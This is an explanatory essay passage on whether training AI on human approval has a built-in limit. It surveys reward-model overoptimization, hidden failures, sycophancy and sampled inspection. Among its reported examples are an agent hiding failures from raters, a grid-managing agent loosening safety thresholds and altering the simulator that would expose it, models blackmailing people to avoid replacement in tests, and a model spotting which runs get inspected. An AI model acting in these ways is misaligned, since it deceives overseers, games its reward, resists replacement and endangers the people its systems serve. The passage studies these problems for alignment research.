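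This equation holds if a success is worth 1 and a hidden failure 0, but it also holds if a success is worth 0 and a hidden failure 2.2. An algorithm that settled on the second pair of values would optimize for hidden failures. More scores of the same kind can't rule this out, because every clean log gives the same equation. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty about the values "the ambiguity", and prove that even unlimited comparisons can leave enough of it to permit very bad policies.

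Extra information can remove the ambiguity. If developers can assume that a failure is equally bad whether or not the agent hides it, then a hidden failure is worth 0 and a success must be worth 1. The algorithm, which has access to the real outcomes, would then prefer the honest policy. Letting the rater inspect some of the computers directly would also remove the ambiguity.

Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that, where no ambiguity exists, slightly wrong assumptions about the rater's beliefs lead to only slightly wrong conclusions. The correction is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to specify those beliefs, which vary from person to person, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of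 a complicated system. So far it is a proof of concept for simulated raters.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect reward

The theorem assumes that training finds the policy with the highest apparent value, but actual training stops well before that. Research on overoptimization examines how much the stopping point matters. Researchers had often observed overoptimization before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted formulas to it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

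Human comparisons were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the true score. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the true score followed this formula:

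true score = d(α − βd)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the second *d*, so the decline is more gradual.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't make the policy any better at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This is weak evidence against the idea that larger models exploit their judges more, because the experiment compared only two sizes and the researchers considered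 both models too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* supports only part of the argument about a built-in limit, though it is often taken as support for the argument as a whole. In the experiment, the large reward model's labels were correct by definition, so the policy could exploit only the places where the small reward model failed to match them. More labels help with that problem, but the argument is about places where the labels themselves are wrong, and more labels from the same raters don't correct those errors. Gao and colleagues say their setup doesn't capture this kind of error, and they give the example of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

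Later work has filled in the picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true score. Correcting for the length of answers did not cure the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits safe optimization. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

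√(min(log M, K))

Allowing K to grow faster than log M therefore risks overoptimization without any benefit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which doubles the useful amount of optimization but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula fit experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. Some of those experiments included random labeling errors, but none included errors biased in the same direction.

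Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which studies fixed objectives that reward outcomes. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing such an objective does worse than an agent acting at random, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that would have exposed the danger.

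Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization against an imperfect objective is sometimes better than none. Their pessimistic theorem relies on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or nothing about outcomes outside a group of similar ones. Reward models are useful because they generalize much better than this assumption allows.

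*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that an objective with any amount of error, however small, can be catastrophic. The proof uses a deliberately contrived objective, though, and the paper predicts that the most natural objectives will be well aligned if developers constrain them tightly. These proofs show that bad behavior can score highly, but not that ordinary training will produce it.

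Limiting optimization is an unreliable safeguard without known answers, because approval may keep rising after quality starts to fall.

Optimization favors exploiting raters only where honesty gets less approval. In the invented example, hiding failures raises approval because the honest policy fails 40% of the time and raters mark it down for those failures. If the honest policy succeeded on every task, it would also get 100% approval, and hiding would bring no advantage.

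### Which problems more engineering could solve

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better versions of it could address, and fundamental ones, which nobody could fully solve without a different method. The table shows how the paper classifies the problems closest to the four premises.

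| Problem | Category |
|---|---|
| Raters see only part of what happened | Tractable |
| Raters have biases that models pander to | Tractable |
| Raters make mistakes through haste or inattention | Tractable |
| Raters cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental |
| Models can mislead raters | Fundamental |
| Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to exploiting it | Fundamental |

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues mention sycophancy both under biased raters, which they class as a tractable problem, and under misled raters, which they class as fundamental. The robot hand is their example of raters seeing only part of what happened, yet it also misled those raters. They acknowledge that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. A problem can be fundamental in their sense and still get smaller, so evidence that a critic or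 a debate helps raters doesn't refute them. They recommend combining RLHF with other safety measures that fail in different ways.

Quan Cheng makes a stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper without experiments. Cheng argues that what makes an answer better depends on the person, the context and many qualities, and that a choice between two answers loses most of this information. Agreement with the user is a simple feature that the choices still capture, so models learn it. On this view, no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the fault lies in the kind of question raters answer. Cheng proposes that developers instead ask what is *wrong* with an answer, since errors are separate, checkable and in principle possible to list.

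Comparisons lose information. Casper and colleagues give the example of one action that raters always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The second has an average value of 4, but it loses 60% of comparisons. Numerical ratings would avoid this loss, however, and they are still a form of approval. Losing information also doesn't guarantee a preference for agreement. Public reward models scored corrections above agreement on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, which would be hard to explain if comparisons always taught sycophancy.

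Asking raters what is wrong with a response also doesn't make them better informed. A rater who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will mark a correction of that belief as an error. Cheng concedes that this approach may be hard to apply to qualities such as helpfulness and tone, and much of social sycophancy is a matter of tone.

Other researchers try to measure bias and subtract it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines many cheap comparisons from an AI judge with a smaller number from people, and uses the human ones to correct the judge. This worked better than mixing the two. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 50% of the time and the judge chooses it 60% of the time. Developers can estimate the 10-point difference and remove it. But if people also choose it 60% of the time, because they share the judge's mistake, there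 is no difference to find. Shapira and colleagues' proposed penalty for agreement has a similar limit, since developers can't penalize agreement with a false belief without a way to detect it.

### How much checking is enough

Developers can make hiding failures score worse than honesty without catching every hidden failure. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive evaluations, in which the rater sees everything, with many cheap ones. Suppose developers thoroughly inspect a random 10% of the agent's runs and score any hidden failure they find at −9. In 100 runs, the hiding policy gets 50 points for its successes and 45 for the hidden failures that nobody inspects, then loses 45 for the five that inspectors find. Its average score per run drops from 1 to 0.5, below the honest policy's 0.6.

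Inspectors may miss errors too. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and others in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries, even with unlimited time. If inspectors recognize only two of the five hidden failures, the hiding policy's average rises back to 0.8. Developers could lower it to 0.5 again with a score of −24, but every false accusation would then bring the same severe penalty. The method fails completely only for errors that no inspection would catch, or if the model can tell which runs inspectors will check.

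Approval training therefore has a built-in limit only if some errors escape detection by every judge that developers can afford to use even occasionally, and if training on detected errors doesn't reduce the undetected ones. The fact that hurried raters get fooled is not enough to establish such a limit.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic on the second point. In the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that simple interventions have been very effective. For example, Anthropic added some training examples, prompts and synthetic reward data to address harmful behavior by agents in tests, such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of such behavior fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

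In this measurement, an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behavior and an AI judge reviews the results. Leike calls this method very imperfect. The result is good evidence that corrections generalize beyond the exact examples in the training data, but it can't show that they extend to errors the judge would miss.

Leike's optimism also depends on people being able to read and understand what models do. Once they can't, Leike expects alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can see or fully trust, and calls this the hard, unsolved part of the problem. Anthropic's research on supervising difficult tasks without clear answers had made little progress in 2025. Others who are fairly positive about current models also see the problem as unsolved. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.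 *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

Leike proposes building an AI researcher about as good as human ones, whose work people can still check, and having it solve the harder problem. A commenter under the essay objected that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. For example, if two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 20%.
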